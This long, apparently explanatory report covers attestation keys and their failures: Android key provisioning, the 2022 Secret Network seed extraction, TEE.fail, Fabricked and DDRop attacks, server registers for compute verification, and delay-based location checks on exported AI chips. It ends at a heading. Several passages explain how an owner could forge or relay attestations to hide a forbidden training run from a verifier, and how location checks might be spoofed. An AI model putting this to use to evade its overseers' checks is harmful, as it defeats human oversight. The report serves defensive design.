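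The design document describes a plan to protect this secret in stages. At first, the TEE holds the key that signs requests. In the next stage, only the phone's built-in startup code can use the original key, and later software gets keys derived from it. Finally, the processor maker also records or certifies the public key, before the phone maker does. This should make it harder to add a false key to the factory record.

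Google states that leaks affect only the older factory keys. Newer phones generate their own keys, so factories no longer handle private keys that could leak, but individual keys offer less protection against a flaw that many phones share. Generating keys requires good random numbers, and one bad design could make the keys of millions of phones guessable. Moghimi and colleagues at Google analysed 1.5 trillion samples from about 600 million Android devices in spring 2024 and found that some devices generated poor random numbers for their cryptography. The chip maker Unisoc confirmed a vulnerability in the signatures from its latest TEEs, and Google traced some weak RSA keys to a flaw that it had already fixed. The study tested keys that were made for it or that it supplied, so its results do not show that any attestation keys leaked.

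### What the issuer has to protect

Giving each app a different attestation key protects privacy without requiring large batches of phones to share a key, since a bank and a dating app no longer receive matching certificates. Google also divides the work between its servers, so the server that recognises the phone does not see the attestation keys in the request. Bires writes that this prevents Google from linking a key to a phone. Phone owners have to trust Google to keep the servers separate, because it runs them all.

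The certificates also offer a limited way to detect clones. The 2026 version of the Android Open Source Project's *Key and ID attestation* describes a field that gives the approximate number of certificates Google has issued to a phone in the past 30 days. A number far above the average can be a sign of abuse. If a thousand clones requested certificates as the same phone, the count would probably reveal them. A single clone would only double the count, or leave it unchanged if the owner kept the original switched off.

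Short-lived certificates require a signing system that can take requests from the internet at all times. With batch keys, Google needed to sign only a few certificates for every 100,000 phones and could have done so on a machine without a network connection. Certificates that last two months need replacing at least six times a year, so a million phones need at least six million signatures a year, even if each phone uses only one key. An intruder who gained control of the signing system, or who could add entries to the factory record, could get valid certificates for phones that did not exist.

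Uncompromised phones also depend on the issuer to renew their certificates. A phone that stays offline for longer than its certificates last can't produce a valid attestation until it reconnects. This is a minor inconvenience for most phone owners, but some operators may want to keep an AI data centre off the internet for security. They would need another way to bring in new certificates, and the issuer could stop their chips from producing valid attestations by refusing to renew them.

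### The slow changeover and the new root key

Remote provisioning began as an option in Android 12. Bires announced in March 2022 that Android 13 would make it compulsory, but Google's pages differ on which release did so. In November 2025 the Android Open Source Project's documentation still listed Android 13, and the 2026 version lists Android 15. According to Android Developers, remote provisioning is optional under the policy for Android 15, and phones launching with Android 16 use it exclusively. Batch keys will remain in use until people stop using the older phones that contain them.

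In 2026 Google also replaced the root key for phones with remote provisioning. The new root began signing certificate chains on 1 February, and Google set 10 April as the deadline for these phones to use only the new root. Bayton's *What is the key attestation root certificate change in 2026?* reports that the switch has taken place. Google presents the change as an improvement in security and reliability, not as a response to a theft. It also plans to add another root key designed to withstand quantum computers.

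Google asked app makers to add the new root to their verifiers by January 2026. It advises against having verifiers download trusted roots automatically at runtime, because of the security risk, so companies have to make the change through their own formal process. They also have to keep the old root, because phones with factory keys cannot move to the new one. If somebody stole the old root key, verifiers would have to remove that root without months of notice, and every phone that still relied on a factory key would no longer be able to pass attestation.

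## One seed shared by every machine: the Secret Network in 2022

The Secret Network, a blockchain, gave the same seed to every machine that joined and used it to encrypt data. Anyone who copied the seed could keep reading old data even after the network moved to a new one. A stolen SecurID seed, by contrast, only let a thief impersonate someone, so it became useless once RSA replaced the token. In October 2022, researchers told the Secret Network's developers that they had copied the seed from a machine they had bought and registered themselves.

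### How a new machine got the seed

A blockchain is a shared record of transactions kept by many independently run computers, called nodes. The nodes can also run small programs, called smart contracts, that move money or other assets. On most blockchains, anyone can read the transactions and the contracts. In September 2020 the Secret Network introduced contracts that kept their inputs and balances private, and by early October 2022 its coins were together worth about $150 million.

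The contracts ran on Intel SGX, a trusted execution environment that creates protected areas, called enclaves, in a processor. A user encrypted a message with the network's public key. The enclave in each node decrypted it, ran the contract and encrypted the new balances for storage. Every enclave therefore needed the same keys. SCRT Labs, the company that developed the network, designed the enclaves to derive all of these keys from one 32-byte number, the consensus seed.

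Van Schaik, Seto and colleagues, in *SoK*, describe how a new node received it:

1. The new node's enclave generated a key pair, and Intel's attestation service confirmed that the enclave was running on a genuine SGX processor.
2. The node published its public key and Intel's report on the blockchain.
3. The enclaves of existing nodes checked the report. The new node had to run the same code as they did, on hardware that Intel considered safe from known flaws.
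4. They encrypted the seed with the new node's public key and published the result, which only the new enclave could decrypt.
5. The new enclave saved the seed to disk, encrypted with a key available only inside that machine's enclave, so it did not have to attest itself again after every restart.

Validators, the nodes that propose new blocks of transactions, had to be among the 80 nodes with the largest deposits, which required at least $35,100 in October 2022. A node that only kept a copy of the records and answered queries needed no deposit. SCRT Labs deliberately allowed this because some services, such as websites that display transactions, needed to query the encrypted data. These nodes took no part in the network's decisions, but they held the same seed as the validators.

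### The weakest of *n* machines

Every machine in the Secret Network held a copy of the same seed, whereas RSA had kept millions of seeds in one place. If each of *n* machines has a chance *p* of leaking the seed in a given year, and the leaks are independent, the chance that at least one machine leaks it that year is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 1 per cent, this is about 10 per cent for ten machines and 63 per cent for a hundred.

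The formula underestimates the risk to a network that anyone can join, because a thief can buy a machine of the weakest model that still passes attestation and add it to the network, instead of attacking the machines already there. The seed was therefore only as safe as that model, even if no honest operator used it.

SCRT Labs misjudged which processor models could join the Secret Network. The network accepted machines that were not servers, although SCRT Labs' documentation said that nodes needed a feature found on server hardware. Van Schaik and colleagues report that this documentation led the network's community to believe a flaw published in August 2022 did not affect the network. At least one line of server processors also had the flaw.

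The seed had also never changed, so a leak from any one machine would expose everything the network had encrypted since its private contracts began, and everything it encrypted afterwards until somebody replaced the seed.

The design did protect users' money. Nodes agreed on the order of transactions by ordinary blockchain methods that did not depend on enclaves, so a thief with the seed could not create coins or spend other people's. *How Stuff Gets eXposed*, the researchers' SGX.Fail website, mentions an exception for digital collectibles that contain secret login keys, which a thief could read and use.

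### What the researchers could read

The flaw, called ÆPIC Leak, affected certain Intel processors and could expose data from inside an enclave. Its discoverers reported it to Intel in December 2021 and published it on 9 August 2022. The SGX.Fail researchers then bought a server with an affected processor, joined the network by following its public instructions, and used the flaw to read the seed from their own machine.

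Attestation should have kept that server out. But two months after publication, Intel's service still rated affected machines as trusted, and Intel planned to keep trusting them until as late as 7 March 2023. Owners could get the fix only through a firmware update from the maker of their computer or motherboard. Van Schaik and colleagues found that, for earlier SGX flaws, the median of six such companies took 52 days to offer updates for half of its affected products. HP took 25 days and Lenovo 125. Rejecting unpatched machines at once would have locked out many honest owners who had no patch to install. Google faces a similar choice when it considers revoking a batch key that honest owners' phones still use.

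With the seed, the researchers could decrypt any message sent to a contract and all the data that contracts stored, including account balances and transfer histories. They tested this only on their own transactions and on a private image they had created. To prove they had held the seed without revealing it, they signed a message with a key derived from it, and anyone could check the signature against the network's public key. They say they then disposed of the live network's keys.

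SGX.Fail states that the seed exposed all private transactions "since the chain began". Nobody can withdraw the encrypted transactions, because they are on a public blockchain that anyone may have copied. Van Schaik and colleagues were most worried about bulk surveillance of users' finances.

Compute verification could create the same risk if companies gave inspectors encrypted logs of their training runs and many machines shared the key that opened them. If somebody stole that key, anyone with the key and a copy of the logs could read years of trade secrets, even after the key was revoked.

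### Whether anyone else took it

SGX.Fail dates the researchers' private report to 1 October 2022, while Secret Network (2022) says it received the report on 3 October. Both say SCRT Labs stopped new registrations on 4 October by cancelling the credentials that new nodes needed to get an attestation report from Intel. An upgrade on 2 November expelled vulnerable machines and deleted their copies of the seed, and the network began to admit processor types without the flaw. The parties went public on 29 November, and The Block published *Secret Network says it resolved risk from Intel hardware vulnerability* (2022) the next day.

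The two sides disagree about what may have happened before October. SCRT Labs was "confident that no data leakage has occurred", according to the network's statement. Public registrations showed that only about 20 vulnerable machines had joined since August, including the researchers' own. SCRT Labs could connect nearly all the others to operators it knew.

SGX.Fail argues that nobody can know for certain. An attacker who already ran an honest node could have used it to pass the seed to a vulnerable machine without leaving any record on the blockchain. The network calls such offline attacks theoretically possible but "not plausible here", without explaining why. Anyone who had the encrypted seed on a vulnerable machine before 4 October could also extract it years later, and an operator planning this could have backed up the disk before the November upgrade deleted the file. There is no public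 evidence of a theft, but the registration records could not have revealed one of this kind. Users with something to hide would be safer following the researchers' advice to assume that their transactions from before the repair may be exposed.

### Changing the seed by period

If the network had drawn a new random seed every month and its nodes had erased the old one, a thief who stole the seed in October 2022 could have read that month's messages, but those from the previous two years would have stayed private. The thief could also have read everyone's current balance, because nodes need the current key to do so, but not the earlier transactions that led to it.

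The new seed has to be random. If the nodes computed each month's seed from the last one with a one-way function, the thief could not recover September's seed, but he could compute November's and every later one. The network also has to expel the thief's machine before each change, or it will send him the new seed. Expelling it is harder if he has also copied an attestation key, as van Schaik and colleagues did from their server. They think such a key would let an attacker run a false node with no enclave and still receive the seed.

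SCRT Labs had built no way to change the seed, so it had to write one after the attack. Secret Network's changelog shows that the developers planned the change for one upgrade and then postponed it to the next. The release notes list it for version 1.7, which went live on 1 March 2023. So for five months after the researchers' warning, the network kept encrypting users' new transactions with a seed that outsiders were known to have extracted. Version 1.7 also contained a new encryption method with a bug that prevented nodes from restarting and new ones from joining. Secret Network (2023) traced the bug to a counter that never reset, and the network approved an emergency repair on 3 March.

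The network changed its seed again in 2025, and Blockworks' *Secret Token Transparency Filing* reports that it can now do so on demand. Both seed changes followed the discovery of a hardware flaw. Changing the seed regularly would also limit the damage from an unnoticed theft, as expiring certificates do on Android phones. Oasis, another network that uses enclaves, claims that its transaction keys change every period, according to the security firm Hacken.

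### Dividing the keys

SCRT Labs could also have given different groups of machines different seeds. With ten groups, each running a tenth of the contracts, one stolen seed would have exposed about a tenth of the data. But fewer machines would have checked each contract's results, and contracts in different groups would have needed a safe way to exchange data. Splitting the seed between machines, as RSA did with passwords, would have meant running whole programs on data that no single machine could read, which takes far more computation. In 2022 the network announced plans for companion networks that would compute on encrypted data, to reduce its dependence on hardware, but the main network has kept a single seed.

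The seed's secrecy originally also depended on SCRT Labs' signing key. Any program signed by the company could decrypt the seed stored on a node's disk, so a thief with the key and one node could have written a program to read it. Secret Network's proposal for version 1.18 removed this dependence by tying the stored seed to one exact version of the code. If the code has to be replaced in an emergency, the old version releases the seed only with signatures from validators holding 66 per cent of the voting power, or from 11 of 25 named validators. The named list is there in case validators with more than a third of the votes can't or won't cooperate.

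### Admitting fewer machines, and planning for the next flaw

After the 2022 attack, the network restricted new nodes to server hardware, but any server that passed attestation could still join. In September 2025, researchers published WireTap and Battering RAM, two attacks that let someone with physical access to certain Intel servers forge attestations. On the Secret Network's test system, the WireTap researchers got a forged enclave accepted and used it to reach confidential data. According to Secret Network, the researchers extracted no data from the live network.

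The network had already responded in version 1.22, which stopped all new admissions, limited membership to a list of known nodes and changed the seed. Intel was not planning a patch, because it considers physical attacks of this kind outside the scope of SGX's protections. Intel (2025) repeated this position in October, when another attack, TEE.fail, extended the problem to newer processors.

Attestation could no longer show that a stranger's machine was safe to trust with the seed, so when Secret Network reopened admissions in version 1.23.2, it changed the rules. Its members now vote on each new machine. Machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud are an exception and can join without limit. Secret Network also helped found Proof of Cloud, a group of operators who check that one another's servers are in cloud data centres. It argues that nobody could carry out such an attack in those data centres,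 because the providers control and monitor access.

That argument is reasonable if the cloud company and its staff are honest, but in compute verification the company may be the party under inspection. A list of known machines also doesn't protect against a member who attacks his own node.

Planning ahead would have taken the least effort. SGX.Fail suggests that the network could freeze registrations automatically whenever somebody publishes a new SGX flaw. In 2022, this would have prevented anyone from buying a vulnerable PC and joining during the 56 days between the publication of ÆPIC Leak and the actual freeze. It would not have helped with vulnerable machines already in the network. For those, van Schaik and colleagues advise developers to work out in advance how to make secrets worthless on machines that were trusted when they received them. For the Secret Network, that would have meant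 having a seed change ready to run.

The network did get faster at approving upgrades. Version 1.7 introduced emergency votes that last 24 hours, and Secret Network (2023) records one in August 2023 that approved an upgrade against Downfall, another SGX flaw. Developers still have to write the upgrades, however, and SCRT Labs ended its support for the network on 1 September 2026. Blockworks reports that a foundation now hires the core developers, funded by new coins that the network's members voted to create.

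## Attestation keys in Intel, AMD and Nvidia server hardware

An AI server usually combines one or two general-purpose processors (CPUs) from Intel or AMD with up to eight AI chips, most often Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs). Both kinds of chip can sign attestations, which a verifier checks together. Each chip has its own key, unlike the shared keys that made the Android and Secret Network leaks so damaging. But in 2025 and 2026, researchers showed that whoever controls a server can copy some of these keys, or make a chip sign false statements, using cheap equipment or software alone.

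### Intel's, AMD's and Nvidia's keys

Intel gives each server processor a platform key, the Provisioning Certification Key. The certificate Intel signs for this key also contains a number unique to that processor. The platform key signs a second key, the attestation key, which a small protected program written by Intel uses to sign reports for customers. A verifier follows the chain from the report to the attestation key, then to the platform key and up to Intel's root.

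Two Intel technologies use this chain. SGX protects single programs, as on the Secret Network, and TDX protects whole virtual machines, the simulated computers that cloud companies rent out. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, observes that both rely on a single source of trust, the protected program that holds the platform key. Someone who copies the platform key can create a new attestation key, sign it with the platform key, and then sign any report with the new key.

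AMD's equivalent, in its SEV-SNP technology, starts from a secret seed stored in each chip. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, explain why AMD no longer signs with a fixed key. On its earlier processors, an owner could load old firmware (the chip's built-in software) with a known flaw, use the flaw to copy the key, and then sign false reports that the chip ran the newest version.

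AMD now derives a different key for each firmware version by repeatedly applying a one-way function, or hash, to the seed, with fewer hashes for newer versions. In simplified form, version 10 receives the seed after 245 hashes and version 11 receives it after 244. Someone who steals the version 10 value would have to reverse the hash to get the version 11 value, which is infeasible. A verifier who insists on version 11 can therefore disregard the theft, as long as the seed itself is still secret. AMD's online key service supplies a certificate for each chip's key at each version, and these certificates chain up to AMD's root key.

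The makers may hold copies of these secrets too. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) says that the maker of a TEE can certify its attestation key because the maker knows either the key or the secret it is derived from. AMD's key service also keeps one seed for each large cloud company, from which it derives keys that show which company a server belongs to. As with RSA's seed warehouse, a single theft from such a store could expose the secrets of many devices. The attacks described below were all on individual machines.

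Nvidia puts a private signing key in the GPU, and says it fuses the key into the silicon during manufacture and never exposes it to software, firmware or the host computer. Nvidia's attestation service checks the GPU's report and the CPU's evidence, from either TDX or SEV-SNP, against a list of known good values. If both pass, the customer can send in secrets such as the key that decrypts a model. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that the hardware encrypts traffic between the CPU and GPU, and that the GPU releases its keys for this encryption only after attestation succeeds. In Nvidia's tests with one large language model, the protected mode reduced throughput by 1 to 7.5 per cent, so a verifier could reasonably ask owners to leave it on.

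Outsiders can check little of this. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) pieces the design together from scattered sources, because Nvidia had published the code of only one component. Shen and Qin found no public documentation of how AMD protects its seeds.

### How a false CPU report undoes the GPU's

The GPU's signature shows that a genuine GPU is in a certain state, but not which computer is using it. The verifier relies on the CPU for that, because the protected virtual machine is supposed to request a report from the GPU attached to it and pass on only that report. An attacker who can sign a CPU report for a virtual machine that doesn't exist can pair it with a report from a GPU anywhere.

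Using dstack, a software kit for running programs under TDX, Chuang and colleagues presented an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. Two applications, a programming notebook and a chat interface for a language model, then passed Nvidia's attestation while running without protection. The researchers did not need access to the GPU's key.

A data centre owner could use the same method to deceive a compute verifier. The owner might keep one GPU in protected mode, running approved software, and attach its reports to false CPU reports for servers whose GPUs are doing a forbidden training run. Every signature would be valid, but the verifier could still detect the deception by comparing GPU identities, since the same GPU would appear in many servers. The verifier would also have to repeat the check, because Nvidia says attestation is typically a one-time event at startup.

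### Attacks that copy a key

Chuang and colleagues, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, published TEE.fail in October 2025. They put a device between an Intel processor and its memory, recorded the encrypted traffic, and recovered the platform key from patterns in it. The machine was rated UpToDate, Intel's highest level of trust. An earlier study had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but the TEE.fail researchers built theirs for under $1,000 with second-hand parts. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a review from June 2026, the attack takes about 15 minutes, and the researchers also forged a report with nonsensical measurements that still passed as UpToDate.

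Intel lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6 as affected. An update can't fix the weakness because it is in the memory encryption hardware. Chuang and colleagues expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

On AMD's processors, the researchers used the same equipment to extract signing keys from a program running inside a protected virtual machine, but they did not extract the chip's own attestation key. The attack would still defeat a compute meter that ran in such a machine and signed its readings with its own key.

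In a paper published in May 2026, Shen and Qin reported that they had used only software to extract the seed from an AMD EPYC Milan processor, the first generation with SEV-SNP. They ran their own code on the chip's security processor through a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021, and found that AMD had protected the stored seed against reading but not properly against writing. With the seed, they could compute the chip's key for any firmware version. No update can restore trust in a chip whose seed has leaked, because all its future keys come from the same seed.

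AMD replied that no action was necessary because the attack depended on a flaw it had already disclosed. This answer is weak because AMD introduced the versioned keys to prevent a flaw in old firmware from endangering newer versions, and on Milan they don't prevent this. The damage is still limited to one chip at a time, because each chip has its own seed.

### Attacks that make the chip sign a false report

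An attacker doesn't need a copy of the key if he can make the genuine chip sign something untrue. In Fabricked, an attack that researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed in April 2026, malicious startup firmware misconfigures the connections inside an AMD processor so that the processor never sets up one of its main protections. *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that the attack needs no physical access and succeeds every time. A malicious cloud host could read a customer's protected memory, or forge attestation reports so that an altered virtual machine passes as the approved one. The researchers told AMD in August 2025, and AMD released patches for its Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors.

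Installing the patch changes a processor's firmware version and therefore its key, so verifiers can refuse reports from older versions. On Milan (Zen 3) processors, however, an owner who has extracted the seed can sign as the patched version without installing it. The patches also didn't end software-only attacks on the same internal connections. XCA's *Mior* (September 2026) described another, which again produced false reports with valid signatures.

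The DDRop attack, also from September 2026, needs brief physical access. A small circuit board between the processor and its memory drops selected writes, so the processor reads old data as if it were current. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, put the cost of parts at $159 per system when building ten, excluding development and assembly. On Intel TDX, they started their own virtual machine with software of their choice and replaced its recorded fingerprint with that of a legitimate virtual machine. The processor then signed a valid report containing the false fingerprint. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the effect on AMD was more limited and that a simple software patch isn't feasible.

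| Attack | What the attacker gains | Can he forge reports on another computer? | Can an update repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail on Intel | A copy of the platform key | Yes | No |
| Seed extraction on AMD Milan | A copy of the chip's seed | Yes | Not once the seed is out |
| Fabricked on AMD | A chip that signs false reports | No | Yes |
| DDRop on Intel | A chip that signs false reports | No | No |

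After a TEE.fail attack, the owner can remove the equipment, and nothing in the server shows that he has the key. De Meulemeester and colleagues' DDRop board has to be in place when he starts the false virtual machine, so a surprise inspection might find it. But it will be harder to notice from a distance than its predecessors, which were bulky and slowed the memory down, because it runs at full speed and takes minutes to install.

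### A valid answer from a different machine

Even if no key leaks and no chip signs anything false, a verifier can accept an attestation from the wrong computer. Suppose a customer connects to server A, which has no protection. Server A passes the customer's challenge to server B, which is genuine and runs the approved software. B signs a truthful report, and A forwards it to the customer, who then sends confidential data to A. The fresh nonce in the challenge doesn't prevent this, because B did answer that challenge.

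Designers try to prevent relays by including information about the encrypted connection in the report, so that the report is valid only for that connection. In July 2026, SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reported on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, which found that none of the seven methods tried for tying a report to a connection prevented a relay. The affected systems included the one Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages privately.

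Sakurai is less pessimistic. If the report includes the server's certificate as well as a nonce, the attacker also needs the certificate's private key or the attestation key. Setting aside ordinary software bugs, Sakurai argues that the attacker could get either key only by a physical attack. This is some reassurance to customers of a well-guarded data centre, but not to a verifier whose adversary owns the building.

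An owner can't use relaying to invent machines, because B's report carries B's identity. A verifier can learn from the report whether chip B is running approved software. But the verifier may be connected to a computer that doesn't contain B, and may then wrongly conclude that this computer is running the approved software.

### Whether physical attacks should count

Intel's threat model, the list of attackers its products should withstand, excludes physical attacks such as TEE.fail. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations because its threat model also excludes physical attacks, and pointed to its technical paper on what SEV-SNP covers. AMD had given the same answer earlier in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, and both companies gave it again after DDRop.

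Their position has an engineering reason. Intel's older SGX for personal computers resisted such attacks because its encryption changed with every write to memory, but it could protect only 512 megabytes. Intel gave up part of that protection so that the server versions could cover up to a terabyte, about 2,000 times as much. Chuang and colleagues accept that combining the older protection with the larger memory needs further research.

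Researchers object that customers buy these products to avoid trusting whoever runs the machine. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes a TEE as separating the company that runs the chip from the one that secures it. Chuang and colleagues found many applications designed on that assumption, including BuilderNet, a part of the Ethereum blockchain that handles millions of dollars a month. They showed that a dishonest BuilderNet operator could trade ahead of users without anyone noticing. De Meulemeester and colleagues add that the attacker needn't be the cloud company. A technician with access to the racks could install the board, or someone could install it while the server is in transit.

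The makers assume that the provider doesn't attack its own hardware, so customers have to trust the provider not to. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Mahhouk and colleagues, 2025) points out that attestation nevertheless gives customers no way to tell whether their virtual machine is on a trusted provider's hardware or in somebody's garage.

Intel, AMD and Nvidia never promised protection against physical attacks, and a bank that rents servers from a large cloud company may not need it. Compute verification needs it because the main threat is an inspected party that opens its own servers. A scheme that relies on these products as they stand has to control access to the machines by other means, such as inspectors or enclosures that erase their keys when opened.

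The recent attacks also weaken one reason for accepting imperfect tamper resistance. Ansari thought it economically implausible that even a state would physically attack thousands of chips one at a time. That may well be true of attacks that take the chip apart, but the TEE.fail equipment is reusable and takes 15 minutes per machine. Copying 500 platform keys would take 125 hours, plus the time to install and remove the device, so two technicians could do it in a few weeks.

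### A register of 10,000 machines

How useful a copied key is depends partly on what the verifier checks. Suppose a regulator oversees 10,000 AI servers, and a company that owns 1,000 of them has copied the platform key of server 4,217. The company wants to move 500 of its servers to a secret training run without the regulator noticing.

If the regulator checks only that each report has a valid signature and an unbroken chain up to Intel's root, the company can fake every report with the single copied key. It sets up 500 small programs on ordinary computers, each of which answers as a server running approved software, and all 500 reports pass. It could just as easily produce 5,000 reports, and it could add servers that never existed.

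Suppose instead that the regulator keeps a register of each processor's unique number and location. The company can write anything in a forged report, but it has to attach Intel's certificate for the key it copied, which contains the processor number of server 4,217. The regulator therefore counts the report only for that server. The company could move server 4,217 and have a program send its reports, but if it moved the other 499 servers too, they would be missing from the next check. If it used the copied key to report for a second server, the same number would appear twice and the regulator would know something was wrong.

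A copied key can therefore support at most one false machine at a time, or 0.01 per cent of the register. To hide 500 servers, the company has to copy 500 keys. Even then, inspectors can use the list of sites to check for missing servers. If 500 of the 10,000 are absent and inspectors visit 50 chosen at random, they have about a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. If only server 4,217 is absent, the chance is 0.5 per cent, but the company has gained only one server.

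As with drifting keys, a company that clones its own server can avoid producing a duplicate by not letting the original attest. The repair is easier than with Android's batch keys because the regulator only has to strike out one number and ask the owner to replace one processor. The other 9,999 servers are unaffected.

A register does not protect against Fabricked or DDRop, because in both attacks the right chip signs the report at the right site and only its content is false. Fitting DDRop boards to 500 servers would cost about $80,000 in parts, which is small compared with the price of the servers.

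### Recording which machine stands where

Several organisations already keep registers of this kind or issue certificates that serve the same purpose. They mostly want to stop an attacker from passing off a server in his own workshop as one in a guarded data centre.

Google keeps a public register of its TDX machines. According to Flashbots, an Ethereum software company, a verifier can take the processor's number from the certificate in the attestation report and look up whether the machine belongs to Google. Intel has proposed Platform Ownership Endorsements, in which a machine's owner signs a certificate for a similar number, but the scheme covers only Intel's processors. AMD's special keys for cloud companies serve a similar purpose on its own processors.

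Sakurai's TEE Anchor lets any organisation sign certificates for the Intel, AMD or Arm processors it manages. The verifier checks the maker's certificate chain as usual, then checks the organisation's chain and confirms that the processor number is the same in both. An attacker who copies the key of his own server and claims to be inside a bank's data centre will fail, because the bank never signed a certificate for his processor's number. In Sakurai's tests, the extra check took about five milliseconds on Intel machines. The organisation can also revoke a certificate when it sells a machine or finds one compromised, without waiting for the maker.

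Data Center Execution Assurance, a design by Rezabek and colleagues, adds evidence from a trusted platform module (TPM), a separate security component in the host computer. Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* describes the design as combining two roots of trust, one from the chip maker and one from the data centre's operator. Sakurai objects that the TPM has weaknesses of its own and takes 300 to 550 milliseconds to respond. The weaknesses matter for compute verification, but the delay hardly does, since a regulator who checks each server once an hour can wait half a second.

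All of these rely on the operator to identify its own machines. That protects a customer from someone impersonating Google, but it wouldn't protect a regulator inspecting Google, because an operator could sign for a server it had already tampered with or for one in a different location.

The Proof of Cloud registry, run by several independent organisations, depends less on the owner's word. According to Sakurai, each entry links a processor's number to a physical location, and nobody can quietly remove entries. Members may have to see the machine in person, and the evidence can include radio tags that show tampering. A new entry needs a majority vote. zkVerify (2025), a member, described a session in which participants sent machines random challenges, checked their TDX reports as they arrived and compared results. It said a sixth machine would follow in the coming weeks.

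Sakurai considers these procedures costly, and they are for a company that only wants to vouch for its own servers. Registering 10,000 machines at that pace would take far too long. A regulator could do it faster by sending inspectors to read each processor's number when a data centre installs its servers, then signing the certificates itself with a tool like TEE Anchor. The entry would still record only where the server was that day. The regulator would need repeat visits or a way to check location remotely to know that the server hasn't moved.

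The regulator's signing key then becomes a new secret to protect, though a less dangerous one than Intel's root key. Someone who copied the regulator's key could add any processor to the register, but they would still need a maker-certified key for each false server. They could get these by buying cheap servers with the right kind of processor and copying their keys, so the regulator should also keep its own list of what its inspectors saw and compare it with the register.

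These schemes identify the CPU, while a compute verifier mostly cares about the GPUs. If the register listed only CPUs, an owner with one copied platform key could keep a server listed and attach a report from any GPU. The register would need to record which GPUs belong to which server, and someone would have to update it whenever a technician replaced one.

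## Checking the location of exported AI chips

An inspector who reads a processor's number in a data centre learns only where the server was that day. The United States has a similar problem on a larger scale, because it restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China and some other countries but has little means of telling where a chip goes after it reaches its first buyer. Erich Grunewald, a researcher quoted in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, says that smugglers usually import chips legally through a distributor or shell company in a third country such as Malaysia, then relabel them and ship them to China, after which the shell company disappears. A single shipment may contain 10,000 GPUs.

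Congress is close to requiring some kind of location check for exported AI chips. Under one proposal, each chip would sign challenges from servers in known places, and the delay in its replies would show the farthest it could be from each server. An owner who copies a chip's key could defeat this check, so other researchers want to recognise each chip by small physical differences in how it runs.

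### How a delay limits the distance

A satellite positioning receiver on each chip would be unreliable, because the signals often don't reach the inside of a data centre and an owner can fake them with about $200 of equipment. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report by Brass and Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), therefore recommends using servers, which it calls "landmarks", to time the chip's replies.

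A landmark sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs the number with its private key and returns it, and the landmark checks the signature and records how long the exchange took. If it took 10 milliseconds, the signal had at most 5 milliseconds to travel each way. Nothing travels faster than light in a vacuum, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so the chip is at most 1,500 km away. Light in optical fibre covers only about 200 km in a millisecond, so if the signal went by fibre, the limit is 1,000 km. In general, a round trip of *t* milliseconds allows a distance of 150*t* km in a vacuum or 100*t* km in fibre. Any time the chip spends signing is included in *t* and makes the limit looser.

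A long delay proves very little, because internet traffic takes detours and waits in queues. IAPS found that messages between Seoul and Shanghai took about as long as messages between Seoul and Bratislava, even though Bratislava is roughly nine times as far away. The method can therefore show that a chip is near a landmark, but not that it is far from one. Showing that a chip is near is enough for export controls if the landmark is in a permitted country and the chip's maximum possible distance from it doesn't reach a forbidden one.

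IAPS gives the example of a Japanese company that buys a chip and installs it in Tokyo. The nearest landmark is in Osaka, and a message takes 4.665 milliseconds each way. Light in fibre travels 933 km in that time, so the chip must be within 933 km of Osaka, which rules out China. If the company had resold the chip to a buyer in Shanghai, a message would typically take 24.24 milliseconds each way. The chip could then be anywhere within 4,848 km of Osaka, and the regulator would have a reason to investigate.

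The result depends on which speed the regulator uses. With the vacuum speed, the regulator could conclude only that the chip in Tokyo is within 1,400 km of Osaka. Shanghai is about 1,360 km from Osaka, so the regulator could not clear an honest owner. IAPS expects a limit based on the vacuum speed to fail honest chips often, perhaps more than half the time. With the fibre speed, a cheat could in theory send the reply from Shanghai in a straight line by radio or laser. The signal would take about 4.5 milliseconds each way, so the chip would appear to be about 910 km from Osaka, slightly closer than the honest one. IAPS doubts that this would work in practice, because switching the signal between fibre and radio also takes time.

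Another landmark would settle the matter, because if the chip answered one in Tokyo within 4 milliseconds, it would have to be within 600 km of that city, even if the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum. Landmarks are ordinary servers, and IAPS estimates that each costs $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. It thinks several dozen would cover the world well enough to catch smuggling, for less than $1 million over several years.

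An unsigned implementation plan informed by interviews with seven academics, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, proposes a way to set tighter limits on a chip's location. Its landmarks would time messages to one another to measure how actual internet delay relates to distance. Each would then measure the delay to the chip about 20 times and keep the shortest result. The plan cites research that located machines in Europe to within about 100 km using 80 landmarks.

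The tighter estimates are easier to spoof because they assume the owner's messages travel over the ordinary internet. An owner can rent a private fibre line, which avoids the usual detours and queues. IAPS estimates that a line from Kaliningrad, in Russia, to Gdańsk, about 100 km away in Poland, would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month. Messages on a private line still can't travel faster than light in fibre, so the basic calculation holds. But 100 km adds only 1 millisecond to a round trip in fibre, which ordinary variation in network delay could easily hide, so a regulator would need to visit sites near a border.

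In the simplest version of the scheme, one short time measured by a single landmark is enough to clear a chip, so anyone who took over that landmark, or copied the key it uses to sign measurements, could clear as many chips as they liked. The implementation plan reduces this risk by combining measurements from many landmarks in a way that tolerates some false ones. But IAPS cites research in which an attacker who manipulated a third of the landmarks moved the estimated location by about 700 km, and it warns against putting landmarks where the adversary can access them.

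### Timing locates the key

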